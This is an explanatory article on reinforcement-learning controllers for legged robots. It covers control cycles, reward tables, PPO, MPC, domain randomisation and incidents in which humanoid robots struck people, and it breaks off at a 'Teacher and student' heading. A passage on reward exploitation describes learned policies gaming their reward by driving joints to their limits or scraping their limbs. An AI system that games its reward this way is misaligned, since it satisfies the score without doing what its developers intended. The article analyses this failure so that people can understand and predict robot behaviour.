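# Reinforcement learning in adaptive robot controllers and why their action plans are hard for people to predict

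## What a learned robot controller is and what it means to predict it

A robot controller is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. For most of the history of legged robots, engineers wrote these programs by hand from equations for balance and body motion. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the commands, and engineers instead write a simulator, a scoring formula and a training procedure. The procedure is usually reinforcement learning, in which the network controls a simulated robot, the formula scores each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that later attempts score higher. A robot controlled this way can walk over rubble and recover from a kick, but its actions are hard for a person to predict, even with a complete copy of the network.

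The method is now common practice. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls training entirely in simulation "a widely used paradigm" for walking and for getting up after a fall. It also reports that developers now train most low-level networks for walking, navigation and whole-body control mainly in simulation. These findings describe how developers build controllers, not how many working robots use learned ones. The Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, comes with a controller based on equations, which *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) uses as the baseline for a learned replacement. Still, four-legged robots already inspect offshore oil and gas platforms, mines and nuclear sites, so the people who work beside them have a practical reason to want to know what the robots are about to do.

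### One control cycle

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, in enough detail to follow a single 20-millisecond cycle. The software first collects the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate commanded by the operator. It adds the rotation of the body, the direction of gravity relative to the body (which gives the tilt), the angle and speed of each of the 12 leg joints, and the network's 12 outputs from the previous cycle. A laser scanner supplies the height of the ground at a grid of 13 by 11 points, 8 centimetres apart, covering roughly a square metre centred on the robot. The network passes these inputs, 188 numbers in total, through three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and returns one number for each joint. The software scales these outputs and adds them to a standing pose to get 12 target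 joint angles. A faster loop resends the latest targets to the robot 500 times a second until the next cycle replaces them.

The joints do not simply go to those angles. A motor controller treats each target like the rest position of a damped spring and computes a torque by a rule that *GaitSpan* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking and running, gives in its standard form:

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) − Kd × joint speed

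Kordos and colleagues set Kp to 4 newton-metres per radian and Kd to 0.2. If a joint is half a radian short of its target and closing at 2 radians a second, the torque is 4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.6 newton-metres. A joint that must hold a steady load of 2 newton-metres comes to rest half a radian, almost 29 degrees, away from its target. So a technician can't tell from the network's output alone what posture the leg will take. The posture also depends on the load on the leg, which depends on where the other feet are.

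Learned controllers commonly run at 50 cycles a second. The single network in *HuMBLE* (2026), which learns walking styles from human motion, runs at this rate on every robot tested. Frey and colleagues give a range of about 50 to 200 cycles a second for locomotion, 200 to 1,000 for the motors, and under 30 for slower modules such as navigation. The rate affects how the robot moves. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their Go1 network at 50 cycles a second, then ran it at 100 on the physical robot because the robot looked more agile and stable at the higher rate.

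Often a second, higher-level network sends commands to the first. In *LEAP* (2026), a navigation network sends speed and turning commands ten times a second to a walking network that runs 50 times a second. When the researchers gave the walking network a full scan of the surrounding terrain during development, it slowed down or did not carry out the commands near pits and cliff edges, although the navigation network had already accounted for those hazards. Someone who watched only the commands would have predicted the wrong motion there.

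### The terms, and where training happens

*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) sets out the cycle as equations. Simplified, they are:

oₜ = O(xₜ, cₜ, aₜ₋₁)

aₜ = π(oₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = Φ(xₜ, aₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at step t, meaning the position, posture and velocities of the whole robot. The observation oₜ is the network's input, made up of the sensor readings, the command cₜ and the previous action. The action aₜ is a set of numbers that become joint targets. The policy π is the function from observation to action, in this case a neural network. Some policies, including the fly-inspired one, also carry a memory from one cycle to the next. Φ stands for the physics of the body, the motors and the ground. A bystander sees the trajectory, which is the sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on.

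During training, Φ is also a program. Kordos and colleagues ran 7,500 simulated copies of the Go2 in parallel and collected 24 control steps from each before every network update, so each update used exactly one hour of simulated walking. Frey and colleagues estimate that a typical policy is trained on thousands of hours of experience. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the network a little at a time. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) call it the de facto standard for legged robots. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained their policy in about three hours, with 4,096 simulated robots on one graphics card.

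Then the engineers freeze the network and copy it to the robot. The function π stays the same, but Φ now describes a real body on a real floor, and nobody has an exact formula for Φ.

### Controllers that make a plan and controllers that do not

The main alternative to a learned policy is model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller contains a model f of how the robot moves, and in every cycle it solves an optimisation problem. Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, state it as choosing the controls u₀ to u_T₋₁ that minimise

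l(x₀, u₀) + l(x₁, u₁) + … + l_f(x_T), where xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

The function l is the cost of one moment, and l_f is the cost of the robot's final state. The solution is an explicit plan that lists the controls and the states the model predicts will follow. The controller executes only the first control, then solves the problem again from the new state, as Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*.

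A person can look at such a plan, which is why *VIP-Loco* (2026), a paper that combines the two approaches, counts MPC as interpretable. For example, Zhang and colleagues built an interface that shows the simulated states while the real robot moves and lets the operator change the goal or the cost weights during the run.

The plan is short, though, and provisional. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control* (2025), the controller for Nadia, a hydraulic humanoid, planned 0.2 seconds ahead in 20 steps, less time than a person usually takes over one stride, while the control loop ran about 333 times a second. The robot's motion also departs from the plan. Zhang and colleagues had a Unitree H1 humanoid trot in place, once with the planned controls alone and once with fast feedback corrections as well. With only the planned controls, the robot failed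 for a moment and a gantry had to support it, but it did not fail in the same eight-second window when the corrections were added. These are single trials, but they fit the theory, because the predictions come from f and the robot moves according to Φ. Likewise, MPC can guarantee that a robot respects its constraints only in relation to a particular model of the environment, as Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*.

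A reactive policy does not plan even 0.2 seconds ahead; its network computes one action and stops. Such a policy can still prepare for obstacles if it receives a terrain map, in the sense that training has linked certain patterns of terrain heights to higher steps. In simulation, the Go2 policy of Kordos and colleagues, which plans nothing, raised its feet 2.3 centimetres on flat ground and 5.7 on uneven ground. *VIP-Loco* states that purely reactive controllers often fail on difficult ground because they lack predictive reasoning. That claim seems too strong for policies that receive a terrain map. The links between terrain and step height are spread over the network's weights, however, and there is no list of intended footholds for an observer to inspect.

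Engineers can run the policy in a simulator and watch where the simulated robot goes. This gives them a useful forecast that looks like a plan, but it is based on the simulator's physics, and the controller on the robot does not use it. Builders of larger systems also need to predict what a policy will do. *ReCo* (2026) describes a planner that moves a robot's arm while a learned policy walks the robot. The planner needs a prediction of how the body will respond to a walking command, so the researchers fitted a separate model of how the policy and robot respond together, even though they already had the policy network.

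### Three things a person may want to predict

"Can people predict this robot?" is too vague to test, because it covers at least three questions.

Someone standing within reach of the robot mostly wants to know whether it will step left, stop, or put its weight on the loose plank next. A computer can calculate this exactly for one cycle from the observation and the frozen network, but a person can't work it out by inspection because the Go2 policy has about 260,000 weights, counted from its layer sizes.

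A site manager who needs to keep a corridor clear must predict the robot's path. Ten seconds of walking takes 500 cycles, and every action changes the state that produces the next observation. Predicting the path therefore requires both π and Φ, and any error in Φ enters the calculation at every step.

The third question, whether the robot will always reach its goal, is different in kind because it covers every possible run. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's behaviour as a sequence of states, possibly an infinite one. A claim that the robot always succeeds is therefore about every sequence that could occur, from every permitted start and under every permitted disturbance, and one successful run is weak evidence for it. Kordos and colleagues sent their Go2 over a 10-centimetre platform, a 20-centimetre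 platform and a downward ramp five times, with the same starting point, commanded speed and network. It completed four of the five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the one failure is enough to show that the robot does not always succeed.

People can sometimes predict the outcome of a robot's behavior without being able to predict its individual movements, and vice versa. Most people know that a marble released in a salad bowl will settle at the bottom, but few could draw its path. Similarly, when Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked their Go1 robot three times, harder each time, it stumbled and returned to its normal height after every kick. An observer might come to expect the recovery without knowing where the feet would land. A person may also correctly predict each of a robot's next few steps without foreseeing that it is walking into a dead end.

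### Three meanings of "formally specified"

"Formally specified" can mean three different things when applied to a system, and each leaves a different difficulty for prediction. People often respond to worries about prediction by saying that the system is formally specified and therefore not vague.

Predicting a learned controller can mean predicting the output of its network, the policy π. The weights are in a file and the layers are standard, so anyone with the file can compute the exact output for any input. This exactness does not extend to Φ or to conditions the robot cannot measure, such as floor grip. Adaptation and small physical differences matter there. Being able to compute each output also does not make it easy to establish claims about all inputs, and Frey and colleagues regard the certification of such policies as an open problem.

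Or it can refer to the training objective. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz list 5 rewards and 14 penalties, each with a formula and a weight, and training maximises the expected return, the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the total score at step t and γ, the discount factor, is 0.99 in their set-up. At 50 steps a second, a point earned ten seconds from now therefore counts for less than one hundredth of a point earned at once. The formula gives any recorded motion an exact score. It does not describe the motion that training will produce, and getting from one to the other is the difficulty that belongs to this meaning.

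The third possibility is that someone has written the goal itself in a logic, such as a temporal logic with exact symbols for "always" and "eventually". Many trajectories usually satisfy such a formula, and it does not show which of them a given controller will produce, or whether the controller will satisfy the formula at all. People also have to read the formula correctly, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

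An engineer who calls a controller "fully specified" may mean that the controller's weights are specified, while a safety officer takes the phrase to mean that its goal has been specified. The safety officer then comes away with a false belief, even if both people are competent and honest.

### Verification and validation

Even when a goal is written in perfect logic, a system needs both verification, which checks whether the system satisfies its written specification, and validation, which checks whether the specification and the behaviour it allows are what people want.

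A robot vacuum cleaner's specification might require it never to go over the edge of the stairs and to cover every part of the hall floor once a day. To verify the robot, an engineer has to show that no starting position, battery level or arrangement of chairs leads to a fall or a missed patch. Even if the engineer succeeds, the owner may find that the robot cleans the hall at three in the morning and pushes the cat's water bowl across the floor. This behaviour meets the specification because what the owner cared about was left out of it. Further proofs about the stairs would not have revealed the omission; somebody had to imagine or see the permitted behaviour and object to it. If the specification contained only the requirement about the stairs, a vacuum cleaner that never left its dock would satisfy it.

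Different fields use "verification" and "validation" differently. Manganaris and colleagues apply "validation" to checks that give weaker assurance than proof, such as falsification, the search for a single case in which the system breaks its specification. As the terms were used in the vacuum cleaner example, falsification is a tool for verification, because it takes the written requirement as given. Validation in that sense depends on a person who can tell what a specification permits. That person faces the prediction problem again, and has to interpret a formula as well as watch the robot.

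## How a reward with many terms becomes a way of moving

Developers who train a walking robot seldom specify where each foot should go. Their reward formula usually has a few terms for obeying the operator and many more that penalize side effects such as slipping, jerking or straining a joint. The resulting gait depends on how these terms trade off and on the course that training happened to take, which the formula doesn't show.

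### What training maximises

The return G, the discounted sum of rewards, differs from run to run because each simulated robot meets random commands, floors and disturbances. Training therefore maximises the average, called the expected return. In the simulator Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used for their Go1, commanded speeds ranged from 2 metres a second backwards to 3 forwards. Every 10 to 15 seconds, the simulator also pushed the robot by setting its speed to a random value of up to 1 metre a second. Rare situations have little effect on the average, so a network can handle them badly and still score almost perfectly.

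The discount factor γ sets how heavily future rewards count in the return. With γ at 0.99, a robot that earns 1 point at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. About 63 of those 100 points come from the first 100 steps, which last two seconds at 50 steps a second. Training with this setting therefore mostly optimizes rewards over the next few seconds, even if the robot's job takes an hour.

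### A real reward table

The reward for one step is the weighted sum of all 19 terms in Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's table. The lines below show seven of them, with invented values for a robot that should be walking at 1.0 metre a second.

| What the term measures | Weight | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed error, as exp(−error) | 5 | robot moves at 0.7 m/s | +3.70 |
| Turning error, as exp(−error/2) | 5 | no error | +5.00 |
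| Tilt of the body | −5 | 10 degrees | −0.87 |
| Speed of a foot that is touching the ground | −1 | slips at 0.2 m/s | −0.20 |
| Squared force on the feet | −0.00002 | 100 newtons on one foot | −0.20 |
| Thigh contact | −10 | one thigh touches something | −10 |
| Joint beyond its position limit | −100 | one joint | −100 |

The weights alone are a poor guide to which terms matter, because the terms have different units. The weight on foot force is very small, but the term squares the force, so 200 newtons on one foot subtracts 0.80 points and 1,000 newtons subtracts 20. One joint past its limit for a fiftieth of a second cancels the reward from 20 steps of perfect speed tracking.

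Three more rewards concern the feet. One rewards keeping each foot in the air longer than 0.175 seconds, another concerns foot height, and the third rewards timing. The timing term multiplies scores for feet that should move in step and feet that should alternate, so one badly timed pair lowers the whole product. Its weight of 10 is the largest positive weight in the table, so the developers partly prescribed the gait. The remaining penalties discourage sudden changes in the commands, rocking of the body, departures from the standing pose, uneven air times, calf contact, and high joint torque, speed and acceleration.

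Even a published formula may not be the one the computer ran. The paper gives the foot-height reward as exp(−Σ(height − 0.08)), with heights in metres. By that formula, the reward is 1.38 when all four feet are on the floor and 1.00 when all four are raised to 8 centimetres, although the paper weights this term and air time heavily so that the robot lifts its feet. The printed version probably lacks an absolute value sign. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (Pal, Kolathaya and Ghosal, 2026) prints several penalties with a minus sign in both the formula and the weight. The two signs cancel, so a robot trained on the table exactly as printed would earn points for letting its feet slip. These are surely typesetting errors, since both teams' robots walked, but anyone who tried to predict the robots' behaviour from the printed tables would get those terms backwards.

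### How PPO changes the network

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual training algorithm, begins with a network whose weights are random, so the robot falls over almost at once. During training, the network outputs the middle of a bell curve for each joint, and the software draws the command at random from that curve. This gives the algorithm slightly different actions to compare.

Each round starts with data collection: the simulated robots act for a short stretch while the software records every observation, action and reward.

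The algorithm then scores each action against expectation. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from any given state. If V is its prediction, the surprise at one step is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Suppose the critic predicts 40 points from here on. The robot takes an action, earns 0.8, and arrives in a state from which the critic predicts 41. The surprise is 0.8 + 0.99 × 41 − 40, or 1.39, so the outcome was better than predicted. PPO usually adds the surprises of later steps, with shrinking weights, because a good foot placement may not raise the reward until several steps later. The total is the action's advantage, A.

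Next, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that actions with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative one less likely. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is often 0.2. Once a good action is 20% likelier than before, making it likelier still brings no further gain in that round. The cap matters because the data came from the old network, and the recorded advantages become misleading when the new network behaves very differently. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz limited the change in a second way: their software tuned its step size to hold a measure of the difference between old and new action probabilities, the KL divergence, near 0.01.

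Then the algorithm discards the data and starts again. Their training took 5,000 rounds, at about two seconds a round.

PPO works with the total score, so it treats a step on which the robot tracked its target speed well but slipped the same as one on which it was slow but steady, if the totals are equal. PPO also makes small improvements to what the network already does instead of searching all possible gaits, so it can settle on a decent gait when a better and quite different one exists.

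### Two gaits and one weight

An invented example shows how a small change in one number can change the gait. Suppose that the reward has two terms, one for matching the commanded speed and one against effort:

r = exp(−(speed error)²/0.25) − w × (squared torque)

The operator commands a speed of 1.0 metre a second. The robot walks at that speed in gait A, with a squared torque of 1,000, and at 0.7 metres a second in gait B, with a squared torque of 400.

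| Weight w | Score of gait A | Score of gait B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.0006 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

At the lower weight, gait A scores higher and the robot walks at the commanded speed. At the higher weight, the best-scoring robot always walks 30% too slowly, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The two gaits score equally at a weight of about 0.0005. A person reading the formula with either weight would see the same two aims, speed and economy. To work out which gait training should favour, they would also need the torque figures for both, and in practice nobody has a list of the candidate gaits in advance.

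Developers face this trade-off in practice. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, warn that penalising effort too strongly can worsen performance on the task itself. Pal and colleagues tuned their reward weights by trial and error until they had balanced forward progress, stability and the behaviour of the robot's spring-loaded feet.

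The two-gait example is sensitive to the fourth decimal place of a weight because the effort penalty is about as large as the reward for speed. Not every learned gait is this sensitive. In *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026) kept the contribution of each penalty one or two orders of magnitude below that of the task rewards, and set every penalty weight to a power of ten. They report successful training without extensive tuning, using the same reward table for a four-legged ANYmal D and a two-legged TRON1. In the two-gait example, a weight of 0.00001 could double or triple without changing the result. The drawback of small penalties is that they mostly affect the choice between motions that do the task about equally well, and do little to discourage a side effect that really helps the robot reach its goal.

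### The price of a fall

A weighted sum forbids nothing. It puts a price on each event, including a fall, and training can accept the price.

In another invented case, a robot earns 0.8 points a step and a fall ends the run. With γ at 0.99, staying upright indefinitely is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.99), or 80 points. A manoeuvre with a 3% risk of falling therefore lowers the expected total by 0.03 × 80, or 2.4 points. If the manoeuvre cuts a corner and so gains 5 extra points, it is better by 2.6 points, and PPO will make it more likely.

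The developers might add a penalty for falling. It would have to exceed about 87 points for the 3% risk to outweigh the 5-point gain. But a manoeuvre with the same gain and a 2% risk would still increase the expected reward, and a penalty just large enough to rule that out would still allow a 1% risk. A finite penalty only lowers the level of risk at which training stops reinforcing the manoeuvre. The discount factor also limits how much future reward the robot can lose by falling. In the example, losing every future step removes 80 points, the equivalent of two seconds of undiscounted walking, whether the robot would have worked for another minute or another ten years.

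Zhang and colleagues' simulator ends a run early and deducts 10 points once if the robot tips over too far, its body hits something with a force greater than the robot's weight, a thigh accelerates too sharply on landing, or the robot moves less than half a metre in five seconds while still more than a metre from its goal. Standing exactly on the goal for the last four seconds of a run earns 100 points before discounting, and facing the right way for the last two earns another 50. So a robot that falls on the way loses far more in missed rewards than in the penalty, and a robot that is about to fail anyway has only those 10 points left to lose. The rule about lack of progress keeps the robot from avoiding a fall by stopping in front of the obstacle and staying there.

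### Gaits that no term describes

In some experiments, robots developed a style of walking that no reward term described. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained several four-legged robots with only four terms: matching the commanded velocity, using little energy, avoiding collisions, and putting the feet down gently. None of these terms refers to the knees, but one of the robots, ANYmal, began to walk with straighter knees than before. This saves energy because a nearly straight leg needs less motor torque to carry weight.

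The energy term that favoured this gait is small. At a commanded speed of 1 metre a second, using an extra 100 watts subtracts 0.008 points from the reward at each step, while perfect velocity tracking adds 0.4. Even so, the real robot used much less energy than an earlier one. On a 400-metre running track, ANYmal D covered 4,120 metres on one battery charge, while the older ANYmal C, with a controller from earlier work, had covered 2,640. The cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance, fell by 32%, from 1.86 to 1.27. Besides the reward, the two runs differed in the version of the robot, the simulator model and the air temperature, which was 10 degrees Celsius on one day and 26 on the other. Bjelonic and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to a simulator that modelled the motors accurately enough for them to train without randomly varying the robot's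 dynamics. The straighter knees are good evidence that a gait can come from an energy term, but the 32% reduction can't be attributed to that term alone.

Zhang and colleagues rewarded their four-legged robot for being at the goal at the end of a run, with a small bonus for moving roughly towards it, but did not specify how to get there. It learned to press its knees against an obstacle while climbing, though no term specifically rewarded this. The researchers chose not to score where the feet land, because a foothold near an edge helps in climbing but is dangerous on stepping stones. The robots also learned to cushion their landings after the team set limits on thigh acceleration based on measurements of dogs and humans. An engineer could have predicted from the table that hard landings would become rarer, but it would have been much harder to predict whether the robot would bend its legs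 to absorb the shock or find a way down without jumping.

Pal and colleagues instead used a clock to set when each of their robot's feet should be on the ground and when it should be in the air. Other reward terms keep the body at a set height and penalise a foot for landing away from the spot calculated from the robot's motion. Someone who knows the clock can predict roughly when each foot will lift, but the clock rules out any better rhythm that training might have found.

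The experiment by Choi and colleagues most directly tests whether the objective determines the gait. They trained a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, to walk on flat ground. Early in training, they tilted gravity by up to 5 degrees in the direction of travel. At 5 degrees, gravity pulls the robot forward with almost 9% of its weight, as if it were walking downhill. They also added temporary rewards for making progress with little motor work. They then faded out the tilt and the added rewards, and finished training under normal gravity and the ordinary reward. The comparison robots had the same ordinary reward, task, and network inputs and outputs, but no help early on.

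Across five training runs with different random seeds, the robots that had started on the virtual slope finished with a mechanical cost of transport 6.8 to 15.2% lower than the others, depending on speed, and followed their commands equally well. Choi and colleagues also compared runs with matched rewards and found that the tilt itself contributed to the final energy efficiency. Both groups finished training with the same reward on the same floor, but they walked differently because only one group had started on the slope. Longer training might have closed the gap, but developers stop at some point, and the robot keeps the gait it has learned by then. An observer who understood the final reward perfectly still could not have predicted from it which of the two gaits to expect.

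Many ordinary training runs include something similar on a smaller scale. Large penalties at the start can keep a robot from learning to walk at all, so Bjelonic and colleagues phase in their energy and touchdown penalties gradually. The reward weights printed in their paper therefore describe only the last stage of training.

### Behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted

Reward exploitation, often called reward hacking, happens when a network earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Papers on walking robots tend to mention it in passing, to explain an extra penalty. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz write that earlier versions of their policy drove joints to their limits for a single time step, so they added the penalty of 100. Other versions scraped the robot's calves along the ground when it walked backwards, which led to the penalties for calf and thigh contact.

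These cases are mild, and the paper describes each in one sentence without saying how often it occurred. They may not both be exploitation. A robot may scrape its calves because scraping earns more reward or because it hasn't yet learned anything better, and only the first is a fault in the reward. The joint-limit case looks more like exploitation, since a joint that touches its limit for only a fiftieth of a second is probably part of a motion that earned reward.

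Zhang and colleagues guard against a subtler problem, in which a network could collect points through physics that no real robot obeys. The simulator can become unrealistic when a joint is near its limits, so their "simulation fidelity" penalties begin when a joint reaches 95% of its range, 90% of its top speed or 80% of its torque limit. They also deduct a point, scaled by the length of the time step, for each of a list of unwanted events, including spinning faster than 2 radians a second, leaping on flat ground, stumbling, and one part of the robot hitting another. Such a list can only cover habits that somebody has already seen or imagined. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, developers often adjust the rewards repeatedly after watching the real robot, without much structure. As with the robot vacuum cleaner that moved the water bowl, people notice the problem only after it has happened.

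### The Unitree G1 that struck a man

A robot's unexpected recovery motion can injure someone nearby. Futurism describes footage of a Unitree G1 that lost its balance while performing for a crowd in China, hit the ground and thrashed its limbs in all directions. A man who seemed to be its operator had tried to grab it, and the robot hit him in the nose. He later squatted on the ground, bleeding.

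Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot maker, Booster Robotics, shared the video in a post that Futurism reproduces with the date 18 February 2026. He wrote that the robot was "trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Other videos give this some support, as Futurism notes that G1 robots often, though not always, thrash after falling. Origo's *Ha másnak nem, akkor verőlegénynek beválhatnak a robotok* (2026), a Hungarian news article, repeats Chen's explanation but also attributes the injury to human error. Neither outlet quotes Unitree or has a source for the cause besides Chen, whose employer would be a competitor. Someone would need the reward table and the robot's log to confirm his explanation. Without them, it remains possible that a walking controller kept running while the robot lay on its back, in positions that were not part of its training.

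The evidence from an earlier case is no firmer. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the violent movements of a larger Unitree humanoid to badly tuned algorithms that controlled its rebalancing. The people present stopped it by cutting the power. The summary is AI-generated, so it adds little evidence.

Chen's explanation fits the arithmetic of the return. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot earns nothing on the floor and 0.8 points a step once it stands, with γ at 0.99. Standing up after 0.7 seconds gives a return of about 56 points, and standing up after three seconds gives about 18. The slow, careful rise scores higher only if the penalties for moving violently add up to more than 38 points. Neither Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's table nor Zhang and colleagues' includes a penalty that refers to people, and in a simulator without bystanders,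 a kick that would have injured someone receives the same penalty as a harmless one. Those tables are for walking, and Unitree's reward for getting up may differ.

The 0.7 seconds is a real figure for another controller. Antipov (2026), in *Уронить этого робота — ещё не победа*, reports that a G1 trained on 197 recordings of movement, including kung fu, gets back on its feet in that time. This leaves a person bending over the robot almost no time to step back. Origo's article suggests that Unitree make its robots get up more slowly and predictably. A developer could do this by increasing the reward's penalty for fast joint movement, but the robot would then spend longer on the floor.

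Injuries at robot shows also have causes that no reward would fix, and the robots in the following two cases may have done exactly what they had learned to do. 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a Chinese news-magazine article, describes a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang that kicked a five-year-old girl in the face and knocked out four of her teeth. The company running the show identified it as a Unitree product. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and given a wrong command. In Urumqi in June 2026, another humanoid hit a boy in the stomach with a spinning kick during a martial arts display that had no barrier.

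### Other ways to specify the motion

If long reward tables are the problem, developers could shorten them. The best evidence that this can work comes from Bjelonic and colleagues, who used a reward with four terms. They used identical weights on ANYmal and Tytan, another robot of about 52 kilograms, and changed only the energy weight for Minimal, which weighs 4.2 kilograms. All three robots walked without further training on the hardware.

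The short table leaves much of the work to be done outside the reward. The researchers first hung each robot in the air, recorded about 20 seconds of leg motion, and used 10 to 24 hours of computing time to fit roughly 49 numbers that describe its joints. When they left out the motor model, ANYmal could not walk forward reliably and a crane had to catch it. They also moved part of the joint protection out of the reward and into a few lines of code, which reduce any command that would push a joint into its hard stop. At the stop itself, the code cuts the motor's pull towards it to zero, so the network cannot trade that protection for speed. Having fewer terms makes the objective easier to read and argue about, but people still can't predict the gait from it, as the straighter knees show.

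Constraints offer a more direct answer to the pricing problem. Instead of adding a penalty, the developer asks for the highest return subject to a limit:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here C is the quantity being limited, such as energy used or number of falls, and d is the highest average the developer will allow. For the two invented gaits, a limit of 500 on squared torque selects gait B, and a limit of 0.1 metres per second on speed error selects gait A. The developer does not have to guess a weight, and a manager who has never seen the formula can understand either limit.

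A common way to solve the problem is to maximise E[G] − λ(E[C] − d) and raise λ while the robot exceeds the limit. λ is still a weight, but the algorithm now finds it. ECO, a method for humanoids that Choi and colleagues mention, treats energy this way. Bjelonic and colleagues object that constraints partly shift the tuning from the weights to the choice and scaling of the limits. That seems right, since someone still has to decide that 500 is acceptable and 600 is not. A limit on an average also permits exceptions. A robot that may fall in at most 1% of runs can still fall in one run out of a hundred, and the constraint does not determine which run that will be.

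Large language models can also write the reward formula. Bjelonic and colleagues cite Eureka, which attempts to automate reward design this way, though they did not test it. Automation could save weeks of tuning. But the result is still a weighted formula that PPO turns into a gait, and the person beside the robot now has to interpret terms that no colleague chose. Deriving the reward from a goal in temporal logic similarly changes who writes the formula.

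With imitation, the developer shows the robot what to do. In one method, an adversarial motion prior, a second network learns to tell the robot's movements from recordings of people, and the robot earns points when the two are hard to tell apart. Choi and colleagues combined this with their tilted gravity. In simulation, the combination cut the cost of transport by 18.7% at matched speeds. On the physical G1, tilted-gravity training lowered the cost of transport for walking forwards by 16.3% with the motion prior and by 4.5% without it. The 4.5% reduction is within the variation between trials.

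The motion prior rewards movement that looks human, but Choi and colleagues point out that movements can look alike without working the same way. A person's tendons store and return energy at every step, while the robot's motors have to supply it. The robot's limbs also differ from a person's in weight and joint arrangement, so software has to adapt every recording of human movement before the robot can use it. A robot that walks like a person is probably easier for bystanders to anticipate during ordinary walking, though energy measurements can't show this. The resemblance may also lead them to expect human reactions in situations the recordings never covered, such as a fall while somebody's hand is on the robot's shoulder.

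## How a controller adapts to conditions it cannot measure

A walking robot has good sensors for its joints and the tilt of its body. Most walking robots have no sensors for the grip of the floor, the weight of a load on their backs or the torque lost to motor wear, although each of these changes the result of a step. Engineers call such a control problem partially observed. The state x contains quantities missing from the observation o, so two different situations can give the network the same inputs. A network without memory then returns the same action for both.

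### What one controller receives

Even a long list of inputs can leave these quantities out. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, built a controller for the four-legged ANYmal that walked a mountain trail without falling. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, who later searched it for weaknesses, list its inputs:

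| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | 3 |
| Direction of gravity relative to the body | 3 |
| Velocity of the body | 6 |
| Joint positions | 12 |
| Joint velocities | 12 |
| Previous joint targets | 12 |
| Terrain heights | 208 |
| Joint positions at three earlier steps | 36 |
| Joint velocities at two earlier steps | 24 |
| Earlier joint targets | 12 |
| Phase of the built-in leg rhythm | 13 |
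| Total | 341 |

None of the 341 numbers measures friction, payload, motor strength or a push. The 341 numbers do not include the network's recurrent memory, which carries over from one cycle to the next.

A controller can get indirect evidence of conditions it cannot measure from how its joints move. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in *RMA* that a joint's actual movement differs from the commanded one in a way that depends on the load, the floor and the motors. For example, a hypothetical knee with a spring constant Kp of 55 newton-metres per radian and a steady load of 11 newton-metres comes to rest 0.2 radians from its target. If the motor loses a tenth of its strength, the gap grows to 0.222 radians, but an 11% heavier load on a healthy motor produces the same gap. The controller can tell from the joint sensor that something has changed, but it cannot tell from this reading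 alone whether the motor is weaker or the load is heavier.

### Training on many kinds of physics

The simplest remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator gives each robot different physics. For a robot weighing about 12 kilograms, Kumar and colleagues varied friction from 0.05 to 4.5, motor strength from 90 to 110% and payload from 0 to 6 kilograms. PPO then raises the policy's average return over all these conditions. The resulting policy tolerates many of them, but Frey and colleagues describe its behaviour as an average solution that is not tailored to the particular robot or the floor it is on.

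The range of payloads randomised in training can change a robot's whole gait. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for TRON 1, a two-legged robot with pointed feet that weighs about 19 kilograms. They then tested the policies in a second simulator with a 15-kilogram load. A policy trained with payloads of up to 3 kilograms collapsed backwards and completed about 3% of the ten-second test segments. One trained with payloads of up to 20 kilograms stayed up by crouching deeply and walking on its knees, which the researchers counted as failure because they wanted upright walking. An engineer who knew the reward but not the randomisation range would have had little reason to expect this gait.

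Better measurement can replace part of the randomisation. Bjelonic and colleagues fitted models of the robot's joints, which let them train without randomising its dynamics. They still varied pushes and ground friction, because calibrating the robot does not determine what floor it will walk on. Their policy receives 48 numbers, while the critic, which is used only in training, receives 353, including friction and the contact state of each foot. Shi and colleagues searched for rare failures and found that wide randomisation does not rule them out.

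### Teacher and student

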